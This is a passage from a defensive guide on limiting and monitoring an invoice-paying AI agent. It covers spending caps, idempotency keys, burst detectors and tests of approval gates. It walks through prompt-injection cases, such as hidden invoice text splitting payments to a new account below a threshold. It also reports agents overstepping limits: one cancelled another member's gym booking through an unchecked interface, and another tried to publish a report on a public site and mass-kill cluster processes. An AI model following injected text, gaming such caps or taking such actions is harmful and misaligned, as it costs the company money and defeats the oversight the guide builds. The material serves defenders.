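| From the company, per day | Payments spread over many payees and accounts |

The approval threshold should also apply to the total each account has received since a person last approved a payment to it, which the host program can track. The first £490 payment then passes, but the second brings the total to £980 and goes to the approver. Established suppliers need a higher threshold, or the approver would see nearly every invoice. A patient attacker could send £490 a week instead, so the totals for each payee and account should cover a month or more as well as a day.

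Deletions have a similar problem, because a single call can remove thousands of items. ai-tool-guard's *Rate limiting*, the documentation for a library that adds checks to agents' tools, shows a tool that deletes records limited to three calls a minute, with only one running at a time. The limit is meant to break loops in which a tool's result makes the agent call the same tool again. That is enough if each call deletes one record, but in the earlier catalogue example, one mistaken call would have deleted 1,284 files.

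For a tool that accepts folders or patterns, the host program should deduct one token per file. If the bucket holds 50 tokens and refills at 10 an hour, the agent can delete the 37 drafts Tom asked for. It can never delete the whole catalogue folder in one call, however long it waits, because that call needs more tokens than the bucket can hold. It can still delete files in smaller batches, but no more than 130 in eight hours.

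Other tools need their own units. A limit on messages should count recipients, because one email to a mailing list can reach two thousand people, and a limit on database changes should count rows. These counts don't measure how important each item is. A single file may be the only copy of the company's accounts, so an item cap can't replace the rules about which deletions need human approval.

### Which calls share a limit

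A limit also needs a scope, meaning the set of calls that count towards it. If `pay_invoice` and `issue_refund` have separate caps, an attacker who controls the agent can use up both. The company should count both tools' payments towards one cap, because the money leaves the same bank account.

Per-session limits are weak when several agents run in parallel. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that *N* streams of traffic that each obey a limit can together reach *N* times that limit. If the company runs five invoice agents, each with the bucket described above, they can make 15 payments at once and 35 in eight hours, which raises the possible loss from £35,000 to £175,000. An attacker could try to reach all five agents by putting the same hidden text in several invoices.

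Some commercial products set their limits by session. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers a service that lets agents make small payments for online data and tools. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes how a developer opens a session with an expiry time and an optional budget. The example allows $100 over one hour, after which AWS denies further payments in that session. Each new session has a new budget, so an agent could spend $1,000 across ten such sessions. The developer should therefore stop the agent from opening its own sessions and should track total spending across all sessions.

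LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets developers limit the number of tool calls per run or per thread. A thread's count carries over from one run to the next. If developers set only a per-run limit, the agent gets a new allowance every time it restarts.

The firmest cap belongs on the bank account or credential that all the agents share, since every payment has to pass through it. But with a shared cap alone, one faulty agent could use up the day's allowance and block the other agents' payments, and an attacker could cause this on purpose. Smaller limits for each agent reduce this risk. For example, five agents might each have a limit of £5,000 a day under a shared cap of £15,000, so one faulty agent could use only a third of the total.

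### What happens at the limit

When a call goes over a limit, the host program can respond in four ways:

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | The agent can finish without it | The agent looks for another way to do the same thing |
| Queue it | Routine work that can wait | A harmful call runs later, with nobody watching |
| Ask a person | Unusual but plausible work | The person approves it as routinely as the earlier calls |
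| Stop the agent | A hard limit on payments or deletions | Genuine work stops too |

By default, LangChain blocks calls over the limit with an error message and lets the model decide when to finish, though a developer can choose to end the run instead. The default makes sense for a search tool, but ending the run is safer for payments. An agent that has used up a day's allowance by noon is probably malfunctioning, and letting it try something else has little benefit.

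Queued actions need an expiry time. If an agent queues fifty false payments with no expiry, the bucket will release one every two hours, all night. The host program should also check each payment again before it runs and show the whole queue to a person, who may see a pattern that isn't visible in any single payment.

Asking a person for approval when an agent reaches its spending cap is risky, because the cap exists in case the approver has already missed something. Using two limits solves this. For example, the host program could ask for approval at £12,000, then stop the agent at £15,000 with no button to continue. Someone other than the approver would have to change the settings to raise the second limit, because if the approver could raise it with one more click, losses could exceed the calculated maximum.

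Requests at the lower limit need the same reminders and handover as any other approval. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends a reminder after four hours and involves a manager after 24, which is too slow for an invoice due the same day.

The system should tell the agent when it has reached a limit and whether it may try again later. It doesn't need to give the exact figure, which would help a manipulated agent choose amounts just within the limit.

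### Retries and duplicate payments

If the bank's reply to a payment gets lost and the agent retries, the company may pay twice, and both payments may fit under every cap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* cites unexpected retries as one reason agents that handle money need spending limits. These limits only bound the cost of duplicate payments, so preventing them requires a different tool.

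That tool is the idempotency key, which works like the approval identifier that the host program repeats with each attempt. "Idempotent" means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the payment company's interface saves the result of the first request and returns it whenever the same key arrives again. If the amount or any other parameter has changed, it returns an error instead.

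According to *Advanced error handling*, Stripe's software libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically, which covers a lost connection. But if the agent mistakenly calls `pay_invoice` again after paying Northfield's invoice, the library would treat the call as a new payment and give it a new key. The host program should therefore create one random key for each invoice, store it in the invoice's record, and use it for every attempt. If the company pays an invoice in instalments, each instalment needs its own key.

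Keys may also expire. In version 1, Stripe can remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and reusing that key then starts a new request. An agent that lost its connection on Friday and tries again on Monday could therefore pay twice, even with the right key. To prevent this, the host program should check its own payment records and ask the bank about any attempt with an unknown result before sending a payment.

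The spending totals also have to account for retries. Before the host program sends the £4,860 payment, it deducts that amount and one token, and a retry with the same key deducts nothing more. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the host program restores the allowance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes the same treatment for payments that fail at the signing stage. If the bank doesn't answer, the allowance should stay deducted until someone finds out what happened, because otherwise the agent could spend it again while the first payment is still going through.

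### Choosing the numbers

The company can set its first limits from its own payment records:

1. Collect at least three months of payments. Check the largest days by hand, because an unnoticed fraud or duplicate would push the limits up.
2. Find the highest number and value of payments in an hour, a day and a month, for the company as a whole and for each supplier.
3. Set the limits a little above a busy ordinary day, leaving out known peaks such as month-end.
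4. Calculate the largest possible loss. If the company couldn't bear it, lower the limits and accept more delays.
5. Run the old payments through the new limits and count how many genuine ones they would have held up.
6. For two weeks, let the host program mark calls that exceed the new limits without blocking them, with a looser hard cap still in force. Then start enforcing the limits.

Marking is also a standard option for network traffic, and *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* lists it alongside delaying and dropping. A new agent has no records, so the company can use the records of the staff who did the work before.

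In an invented example, a company's daily payments total up to £14,200 on 60 of 63 working days and about £32,000 on each of the other three, which are month-ends. A daily cap of £15,000 would hold up work on the three month-ends. A cap of £35,000 would avoid those delays, but it would more than double the possible loss on each of the other 60 days. The company is better off keeping the lower cap and planning for month-end.

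The plan should name the payments it covers. In the earlier run of 12 invoices, the approver could clear the 11 routine ones, totalling £27,315. The host program could then create a separate allowance for those 11 payments only, including the one to Harbour Print that exceeds the £5,000 limit. A second person would confirm the allowance, and any unused part would expire that evening. If the company instead raised the general cap for the day, an attacker who waited for month-end could exploit the increase.

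### What payment schemes and agent platforms offer

Payment schemes already enforce such limits. In the UK, a variable recurring payment lets a customer agree once to a series of payments whose dates and amounts can vary. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026) lists the standard terms: the payee's name and account, a maximum for each payment, a maximum for each period, and an optional expiry date. The customer's bank must reject any payment outside those terms. Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a payment company's guide for developers, requires a maximum for each payment and for at least one period.

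In the Northfield case, if the agreement fixed the account as the one ending 4417, the bank would reject a payment to the one ending 9032, and nobody would have to compare digits. The invoice company may not be able to use the UK's new commercial scheme to pay its suppliers, though. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that the scheme launched on 2 June 2026 and describes its benefit for consumers who make regular payments to businesses and government. The company can still program its host to reject payments to any account other than the fixed one.

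The Open Banking standard also covers limits set by calendar period. If a customer agrees to a limit of £3,000 per calendar month on 16 June, the bank allows only £1,500 for the rest of June. The full amount is available in later months, so £3,000 could be paid out on 31 July and another £3,000 on 1 August. Banks have to support several periodic limits at once, so the same agreement could include a weekly limit, which would reduce the total that could be paid out over those two days.

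Several companies offer wallets from which agents can pay in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends capping both each payment and the hourly or daily total, and having Fireblocks, not the agent's code, enforce the caps. It also warns that checking the wallet's balance does not limit spending, because a wallet with enough money will pay whatever the merchant asks unless a rule prevents it.

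Circle's *Custom policies* requires anyone who sets a general transfer limit to fill in all four caps, and Circle emails a one-time code to confirm the change. The code protects the limits only if the agent can't read the mailbox. Coinbase lets the user set limits in the wallet's own interface, which the agent can't access.

| | Cap on one payment | Cap on a running total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Banking | Yes | Per day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year |
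| AWS | No separate cap | Per session |
| Fireblocks | Yes | Per hour or day |
| Circle | Yes | Per day, week and month |
| Coinbase | Yes | Per session |

In addition to these caps on value, Open Finance UAE's *Limits and Constants*, part of a payment standard in the United Arab Emirates, sets a maximum number of payments over the life of an agreement. This limit addresses a different failure, in which an agent stuck in a loop can make hundreds of tiny payments before it reaches a value cap.

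A total for the whole wallet doesn't show that thirty small payments went to the same account. A company that relies on one of these wallets should check whether the wallet also supports totals for each payee and account. If it doesn't, the company should keep those totals in its own host program.

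## Detecting looping or injected agents from bursts of calls

A rate limit caps what an agent can do in an hour, but the possible loss keeps growing until someone stops the agent. A monitor can pause the agent sooner by detecting a burst, meaning more sensitive calls in a short time than the agent's normal work would produce.

The monitor has to react within seconds. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case reported by the security company Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to software services in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. An hourly count of calls would have caught the loop too late, but at roughly $3.33 a call, halting the agent at its hundredth call would have kept the cost to about $330.

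### Three bursts with the same count

Suppose an invoice agent attempts four payments in under half a minute. The host program's log could contain any of these sequences:

```
LOOP
11:20:04  pay_invoice  NP-0351  4,120.00 to …4417   error: timeout
11:20:11  pay_invoice  NP-0351  4,120.00 to …4417   error: timeout
11:20:18  pay_invoice  NP-0351  4,120.00 to …4417   error: timeout
11:20:25  pay_invoice  NP-0351  4,120.00 to …4417   error: timeout

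INJECTED AGENT
09:12:00  request      "Pay the Northfield invoice." (Priya)
09:14:02  read_file    NP-0347.pdf   written outside the company
09:14:09  pay_invoice  NP-0347    490.00 to …9032   new account
09:14:13  pay_invoice  NP-0347    485.00 to …9032   new account
09:14:17  pay_invoice  NP-0347    480.00 to …9032   new account
09:14:21  pay_invoice  NP-0347    475.00 to …9032   new account

LEGITIMATE BATCH
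15:30:00  request      "Pay the four invoices I approved." (Priya)
15:30:12  pay_invoice  HP-2210  3,305.00 to …7720   on file
15:30:16  pay_invoice  LC-0098    612.50 to …1064   on file
15:30:20  pay_invoice  NP-0352  2,940.00 to …4417   on file
15:30:24  pay_invoice  RT-5531  1,180.00 to …3398   on file
```

In the loop, the agent repeats the same call and gets the same error. The injected agent switches to a new recipient seconds after it reads an outside document, and it makes four payment calls when the request was for one payment. In the batch, the payments go to four different recipients, all on file, and the request covers every payment.

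For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing reliably ends. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, most often unlimited retries (17) and unlimited tool calls (16). In one project, a planning program keeps asking the model for a plan until it can parse the answer, so it keeps running if the model formats its answers badly. A check for identical calls would miss this loop if the model worded each answer differently. The monitor should therefore also count consecutive calls that end in the same error, whatever their parameters.

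Some repetition is legitimate. Hou and colleagues had to filter out harmless loops, such as fetching a long list page by page. Without that filter, their tool raised 103 alerts instead of 74. A monitor will also raise false alerts about an agent that repeats one call by design, such as one that checks every minute whether a payment has cleared. A tool used for such checks needs its own, higher limit.

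The most useful trace of an injected agent is the destination in its calls. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 20 office tasks with and without planted instructions. In successful attacks, the attacker's email address, web address or other target appeared in the parameters of a call that took an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It never appeared in the 20 runs without an attack. A real monitor won't have the attacker's address in advance, as Rashidi did, but it can check whether a destination is new to the company and whether it first appeared in outside text.

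The delay between the reading and the harmful call is a weaker clue. On GPT-4o-mini, an old model, attacks succeeded in 60% of runs when the planted text was in the first tool result, 20% when it was in the second and 10% when it was in the third. But the agent had usually finished before it reached the later results, so the decline doesn't mean that later reading is safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted instructions. The tasks allowed only a few steps, so we can't tell from them how long an injected agent might wait. An instruction stored in an agent's memory may take effect days later.

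Some bursts fit none of these patterns. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) looked for ordinary-looking settings under which a personal assistant similar to OpenClaw does harm with no attacker present. Their program rewrote the assistant's personality, memory and task files, ran it with simulated tools, and kept the changes that brought it closer to a chosen harmful action. In 39.2% of 1,590 cases, the program found a setting that led to the action. When unclear instructions led the assistant to message the wrong person, it sometimes "panicked", in the researchers' word, and sent a large number of follow-up emails. They don't report how many, so the finding doesn't help in choosing a threshold. But each email in such a burst might have different wording, a familiar recipient and no error, so the main warning sign would be the number of emails.

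The assistant also interpreted vague instructions in the most extreme way and deleted files or messages in bulk. The 39.2% comes from a search that tried up to 125 settings per action, so it isn't the rate at which assistants misbehave in normal use.

### What the log must record

The monitor can separate these cases only if the host program records more than the tool's name:

| Field | What it helps to detect |
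|---|---|
| Time, agent and session | Bursts, including those spread over several agents |
| User's request or scheduled task behind the call | Calls that nobody asked for |
| Tool and parameters, in standard form | Repeated calls |
| Destination or target, and when the company first used it | New recipients |
| Source of each important value | A recipient taken from an outside document |
| Outside content read so far, with times | The likely trigger |
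| Value, or number of items | One call that affects thousands of files |
| Outcome: ran, waiting, refused or blocked | Attempts that never ran |
| Result or error | Loops |
| Idempotency key | A retry of one payment, as opposed to a second payment |

The host program should write the log where no agent can edit it, and should leave out passwords and keys. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose an architecture in which the agents' relevant interactions pass through a layer outside the agents that records each one. Such a layer is a good place for the monitor because it also handles the calls that never run.

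Logs need to record the specific account an agent sends data to, as well as the website. In a test that Help Net Security also describes, Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant copied confidential code to an account that the testers controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the new destination would have appeared in a log of account names but not in a log of website names.

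For scheduled tasks, the request field in the log should name the person who created the job and the date they last changed it, so that "scheduled task" alone never counts as a reason for a burst. Nöther and colleagues tested assistants that had a list of periodic jobs, and 68.7% of the successful settings involved a change to that list. The assistants were generally reluctant to contact their users during these jobs.

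### A detector in six steps

A company can build a simple detector from these fields:

1. Count the sensitive calls attempted in the past hour, for each agent and for the company as a whole. Update the count at every call.
2. Compare the count with a baseline from normal work.
3. Count repeats, meaning the same tool with the same parameters, or the same error several times in a row.
4. Mark destinations that the company has not used before, and note whether the address or account number came from outside content.
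5. Set aside calls that a request clearly covers, such as payments for a list of invoices that Priya approved.
6. Choose a response from the combination.

The last step might use these rules:

| What the monitor finds | Response |
|---|---|
| High count, all covered by a request, known destinations | None |
| Same call fails three times | Block that call and tell the agent |
| One call to a new destination | Send it to the approval gate |
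| Second call to a new destination taken from outside content | Pause the agent |
| High count with no request to explain it | Pause the agent |

The extra signals let the monitor act earlier. In the injected sequence above, it would pause the agent at the second payment. A detector that only counts, with an alarm at four, would have let three payments through. The numbers in the table are starting points, and a company should adjust them after testing the detector on its old logs.

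A message to the agent is sometimes enough to stop a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that processes genetic sequencing data and tends to repeat a tool call after it has finished a task. A check outside the model detects the repeat and tells the agent to write its summary. The check intervened 14 times across six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two times, the agent continued until it reached its cap on calls. In a separate test, a simulated agent that ignored the message also ran until it reached the cap. The message is a reasonable first response when the repeated call only reads data. For payments, the host program should also block the call, because an agent that ignores the message may pay again.

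More elaborate detectors examine the order of calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns how an agent normally carries out its tasks and flags a sequence that breaks the usual order or doesn't make sense as a whole. *TrajAD* (2026) checks every step for invented parameters, loops and redundant actions, and halts the agent before the next step if it finds any. Such a check would flag an invoice agent on its first payment if it paid before matching the invoice to a purchase order, even without a burst of calls.

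### False alarms under a simple model

To decide what counts as a high number, the company needs to know how often normal work would produce it. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate λ. The probability of exactly *k* payments in an hour is:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The invoice agent makes four payments in an eight-hour day, so λ = 0.5 per hour. The formula gives a 60.7% chance of no payments in an hour, 30.3% of one, 7.6% of two and about 1.4% of three or more. If the monitor checks each hour of the day separately, an alarm set at three payments would go off by chance about once in 70 hours, or roughly every nine working days. The chance of four or more is about 0.18%, so an alarm set at four would go off by chance roughly every 71 working days.

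Separate hours have a gap, though. An agent that makes two payments at 09:58 and two at 10:01 never has more than two in either hour. A monitor that looks back over the past 60 minutes at every call closes this gap but gets more chances to be wrong:

| Alarm at | False alarm, separate hours | False alarm, past 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 payments | About every 9 working days | About every 4 working days |
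| 4 payments | About every 71 working days | About every 22 working days |
| 5 payments | About every 3 years | About every 175 working days |

An alarm threshold of four, checked at every call, seems a fair choice here. It would cause the company about one unnecessary pause a month.

### When invoices arrive together

Those figures depend on payments being independent, but invoices arrive in the same post, wait over the same weekend and fall due on the same day. In the earlier run after a long weekend, 12 invoices were ready at once. The Poisson model with λ = 0.5 gives 12 payments in an hour a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion, but this could happen after every bank holiday.

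The company can check for this problem by comparing the variance of the hourly counts in its own records with their average. In a Poisson distribution, the two are equal. If the average is 0.5 but the variance is 1.5, payments cluster. A negative binomial distribution, which allows for clustering, then gives a 3.4% chance of four or more payments in an hour. With separate hourly checks, the alarm would go off every three or four working days, instead of every 71 as the Poisson distribution predicts, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

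Other kinds of agents also make calls in clusters. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from Forcepoint, a data security company, that one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of operations. For a coding or research agent, calls per request may be a steadier baseline than calls per hour.

For the invoice company, the best solution is to exclude planned runs from the count. When an approver clears a run, the host program already creates an allowance for those exact payments, so the monitor can skip them and compare everything else with the baseline. The remaining calls should be closer to a Poisson distribution, though the company should test this before relying on the formula. The new-destination check still has to cover planned runs, because an attacker might try to hide a payment in one.

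If the company can't identify its runs in advance, it can set the alarm from past counts, comparing Monday mornings with other Monday mornings and month-ends with other month-ends. The alarm should be set a little above the highest count the company can explain. Three months of records contain only about 500 working hours, so the company can't tell from them whether a given count occurs by chance once in 500 hours or once in 5,000. The first setting is therefore a guess, and the company should revisit it after a few months.

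### Why the monitor must count attempts

A rate limit can hide a burst from a monitor that counts executed payments. With the company's token bucket, an injected agent that tries to make 50 payments at once gets three through, and the host program holds the other 47. The bucket refills too slowly to allow a fourth within the hour, so an alarm set at four executed payments will not go off.

If the monitor counts attempts, the alarm goes off at the fourth one, seconds after the first. The three payments that ran are still a loss, but if the bucket were the only limit, the agent could have made seven by the end of the day. The alarm therefore cuts the worst case by more than half.

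Calls that the approver refuses or an automated reviewer blocks should also count. They are better evidence of trouble than calls that ran, because the approver or reviewer has already judged them wrong. An agent that tries ten times to delete a folder and fails each time has done no damage so far, but a log of executed calls would not include any of those attempts.

If the bank's connection fails and the host program retries a payment with the same idempotency key, the monitor should count one payment and several retries. Otherwise, retries caused by a slow network would look like an attack.

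Anthropic's Claude Code counts blocked attempts in auto mode and returns to manual approval after three in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit detects an agent that keeps trying one forbidden action, and the second detects one that mixes blocked calls with permitted ones.

The rule should rarely fire by accident. Anthropic earlier reported that 0.4% of ordinary calls were wrongly flagged. If such errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and it would take about 5,000 calls in a session to reach twenty. In practice, one misunderstanding can cause several wrong blocks in a row, so accidental handovers must be more common than these estimates.

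An alarm that went off after a single block would be too sensitive. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included at least one block. At that rate, a company with 200 sessions a day would get about 20 alerts a day. Anthropic presents the figure as a sign that the classifier is useful, but doesn't report how many of the blocks were correct.

Waiting for three blocks is risky if the reviewer is unreliable. The classifier let through 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's own test. At that rate, an agent that makes three independent attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Control also passes to a person at a permission prompt, where people miss most of the dangerous commands. This is acceptable for a coding agent in a test environment, but an agent that handles money should stop completely and wait for someone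 to look at the sequence.

Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that the monitor should also record errors, destinations and the number of items each call affects. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The log would show an error followed by a new destination, with no outside text involved. In a long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier blocked both actions before they ran. If one command covered all the pods, a monitor would have needed to count items, as the rate limit does, to detect the burst.

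### How well trained detectors perform

A company could train a program to recognise attacks from examples instead of writing rules. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested several such programs on records of normal and attacked agent sessions. The attackers had changed what the agent sent to its tools, what it got back, or both.

| Detector and test set | Attacks detected | Normal sessions flagged |
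|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost), RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE), RAS-Eval | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |

ATBench has shorter sessions and subtler attacks. Even the best result, a 7.1% false alarm rate, would be hard to use in practice. A company with 20 sessions a day would get about ten false alarms a week. If one session in a thousand were under attack, only about one alarm in 78 would be real. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of normal sessions.

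These detectors read the full text of every call and response. When Zavrak gave them only the tool names, response lengths and a number computed from the parameters, they scored 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The same type of network scored 0.917 with the full text. This suggests that a log without destinations and values will be of little use against manipulated calls. It doesn't test burst counting, because the reduced data contained no times.

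In Zavrak's study, the detector's score on the reduced data rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, because it had partly memorised which tools each task uses. Anyone buying such a product should ask whether the seller tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data. All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted a single model, so the detector may have learned that model's style as well as the signs of an attack.

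All of this happens after a session has ended, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the agent's actions. There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for a live burst monitor on a payment agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found no method in the work it reviewed that directly detects anomalies as an agent acts. The closest method monitored how agents use their tools. Until someone publishes a rate, a company has to measure its own by running the monitor on its own logs.

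### A single payment and slow theft

The worst gap in detection is a single well-placed payment. The false Northfield payment replaces a genuine one without adding to the day's count, so no method that counts payments can detect it. Content-based detectors also struggle. Zavrak's graph network detected only 21 of 57 attacks (37%) that changed only the agent's inputs to its tools. The new-destination check would flag the false account, but that check belongs before the payment runs, and the approval gate already makes it then.

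A patient attacker can also add payments slowly enough to stay below the hourly alarm. Cumulative-sum detection, a method from factory quality control, addresses this by remembering small excesses from one day to the next. Each evening, the monitor updates a running sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's payments − 5)

The number 5 lies halfway between the normal four payments a day and the six that the company wants to detect. On a normal day the sum tends to fall back towards zero. When the agent regularly makes six payments, the sum gains about one a day. The alarm goes off when it reaches 8:

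```
Day    Payments   Sum
Mon    6          1
Tue    5          1
Wed    7          3
Thu    6          4
Fri    8          7
Mon    5          7
Tue    7          9    alarm
```

None of these days is unusual by itself. Under the Poisson model, about one normal day in twenty has eight or more payments. A total of 44 payments over seven days, when 28 are expected, is much less likely to occur by chance. With these settings, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 170 working days and take about eight days on average to detect a steady increase of two payments a day. This count also has to exclude planned runs, or one busy Monday would trigger an alarm.

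By then the attacker has made about 16 payments of £490, a total of £7,840, so the method limits slow theft but doesn't prevent it. Lowering the alarm level would detect the theft sooner but cause more false alarms.

An attacker who adds only one payment a week raises the average to 4.2 a day, which is still below 5, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. The company can apply the same method to a rarer event, such as payments to accounts it first used in the past three months. If the extra payments all go to one account, it is simpler to check that account's monthly total.

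Damage can build up slowly without an attacker. In one setting that Nöther and colleagues found, an assistant's periodic checklist included downloading a weather image to the disk on every run, with no instruction to stop. Each download was harmless and they didn't come in bursts, but they would eventually fill the disk. A cap on total storage would catch this more easily than any analysis of timing.

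### Responding to an alarm

The host program should respond before anyone reads the alert, because a person may take minutes to look and an agent can do a lot in that time. It should act in this order:

1. Pause the agent by refusing all its new calls, including those that only read.
2. Hold every queued call, and cancel approvals that the agent has not used yet.
3. Suspend the agent's credentials, in case it has another way to reach the bank or the files.
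4. Ask the bank about payments in progress and request the return of suspicious ones.
5. Send one alert to a named person.

The third step is much easier when each agent has its own credentials. If five agents share a bank login, suspending it stops all five. The company should stop all five if it suspects that several have read the same hidden text. Otherwise, it should stop only the suspect agent.

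A burst of fifty attempts should produce a single alert, updated as more attempts arrive. Fifty separate messages would teach the recipient to dismiss them. The alert should contain the sequence of calls and the event that probably started it, taken from the log and not from the agent's own account. For the injected sequence above, assuming a gate that asks only about payments of £500 or more, it might read:

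```
INVOICE AGENT PAUSED at 09:14:13

Reason:    2 payments attempted in 4 seconds to a new account
Account:   00-33-44  5538 9032, first seen in NP-0347.pdf
Ran:       1 payment, 490.00 pounds sterling
Held:      1 payment, 485.00 pounds sterling
Request:   "Pay the Northfield invoice." (Priya, 09:12)
Trigger:   probably NP-0347.pdf, opened 7 seconds before
           the first payment
Also read by:  no other agent

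[Keep paused and call the bank]   [Show all calls]
```

There is deliberately no button for resuming the agent, because someone should look at the calls first and a quick tap on a phone shouldn't be enough to restart the payments. If nobody answers, the agent stays paused and the alert goes to a deputy.

Alerts about payments should go to someone in finance who has the authority to keep the agent paused, with a copy to whoever maintains the agent. A Forcepoint researcher quoted by TechRadar observes that "security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards", while finance staff rarely look at how an agent works. So the people who see a runaway bill may be unable to stop the agent, and those who get a security alert may not know whether Northfield has changed its bank.

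After an injection, the hidden text is still in the agent's context, so resuming the same session may repeat the attack. The company should remove the file, check whether the agent saved anything from it in memory, and begin a new session. It should then review each held call, since some may be for genuine invoices. After a loop, someone has to fix the cause, such as a missing retry limit or a broken connection, before the agent restarts, or it will repeat the same call.

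## Testing whether the gate works

A company should first check that the host program enforces its rules, because measuring the approvers is pointless if the agent can reach the bank without them. It can then measure how well the approvers judge requests, and finally replay past calls through the limits and alarms.

### Checking enforcement

The company sets up a copy of the system that connects to a test bank account. A tester takes the agent's place and uses exactly the agent's credentials and tools. Each test has a known right answer:

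| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Sends an approved payment unchanged | The payment runs once |
| Calls the bank directly with the agent's credentials | The bank refuses |
| Edits a pending payment or a supplier's record | The system refuses the edit |
| Answers the approval dialogue from the agent's session | The host program ignores the answer |
| Changes one parameter after approval | The approval becomes void |
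| Changes an attached file after approval | The approval becomes void |
| Uses an approval one second after it expires | The host program refuses |
| Uses one approval twice, both at the same instant and after restoring a saved state | Only one payment runs |
| Shuts down the approval service | Nothing runs |

The first test matters because a gate that refuses everything would pass most of the others.

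To look for paths around the gate, the tester should send the forbidden request straight to the service rather than ask the agent to break a rule, since an agent that declines during the test may still find a path later. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne whose assistant, built on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude, booked his gym classes. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the member ahead of him and could not undo this. A single direct request from a tester would have exposed the missing check.

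PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, because finance departments have long separated these powers. The tester should try all three actions with the agent's credentials. If the agent can edit Northfield's record, it can change the account on file to match the false one.

The tester should check the outcome in the bank's records rather than rely on the gate's message. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification has to compare the observed state with what the user delegated, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. They also warn that an available takeover button does not prove effective control. The tester should press the stop button while the agent is working through a long list and count the calls that still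 run.

One failure in these tests is reason enough to delay the launch. The company needs to repeat the tests of simultaneous requests hundreds of times, because the fault may appear only with specific timing. It should rerun the whole set whenever it updates the host program, the agent framework or the list of tools.

### Why a log or an approval rate is weak evidence

A log entry that reads "approved by Priya, 10:02" shows that an approval was submitted under her name. It doesn't show what she read or whether she would have refused a request that described the action falsely. Protecting the log against later edits doesn't supply that evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, list auditability and human oversight as separate principles, and a company can have auditability without human oversight.

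Logs also record actions too late to stop them. Besanson (2026) observes that companies often evaluate the rules meant to constrain an agent only after it has acted. A log kept at the gate also omits any call that bypassed the gate. The invoice company can check for such calls by comparing the log with its bank statement. Every payment the agent made should match exactly one approval, standing rule or decision by the automated reviewer.

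The approval rate is weak evidence too, because it hardly depends on the catch rate when harmful requests are rare.

In the Business Times column *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB calls for evidence on where a checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. The column cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. That figure covers a single use, but a company with similar costs has good reason to measure what its oversight achieves.

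### What to measure

A seeded test is a harmless fake of a dangerous request, placed among real ones. The most useful kind copies an ordinary request and changes one parameter. If a test changed the payee, amount and account together, you couldn't tell from a refusal which one the approver had checked. For the invoice agent, one test might change the account, another the amount from £4,860 to £48,600, and a third the currency. A deletion test could name the parent folder, and a message test could add one outside recipient.

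| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded tests refused, divided by seeded tests answered | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
| Wrongly refused requests | Harmless requests refused, divided by harmless requests answered | Some refusals of real requests are justified |
| Decision time | Median time from the dialogue's appearance to the answer | A long time may mean a coffee break |
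| Prompts per hour | Prompts that one person receives from all agents in a working hour | An average hides the busiest hours |
| Catch rate by position | Catch rate for early and late tests, calculated separately | People who reach the late prompts may differ from those who stop early |

If the approver corrects the altered value, the original call never runs, so the correction counts as a refusal. If they ask for more information, the test is scored on their final answer. The company should report unanswered tests separately, because an expired request does no harm but doesn't show that anyone noticed a problem.

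To count wrongly refused requests, someone has to review a sample of real refusals and decide which were mistakes. Every report should include this count alongside the catch rate, since a new dialogue can improve one by making the other worse.

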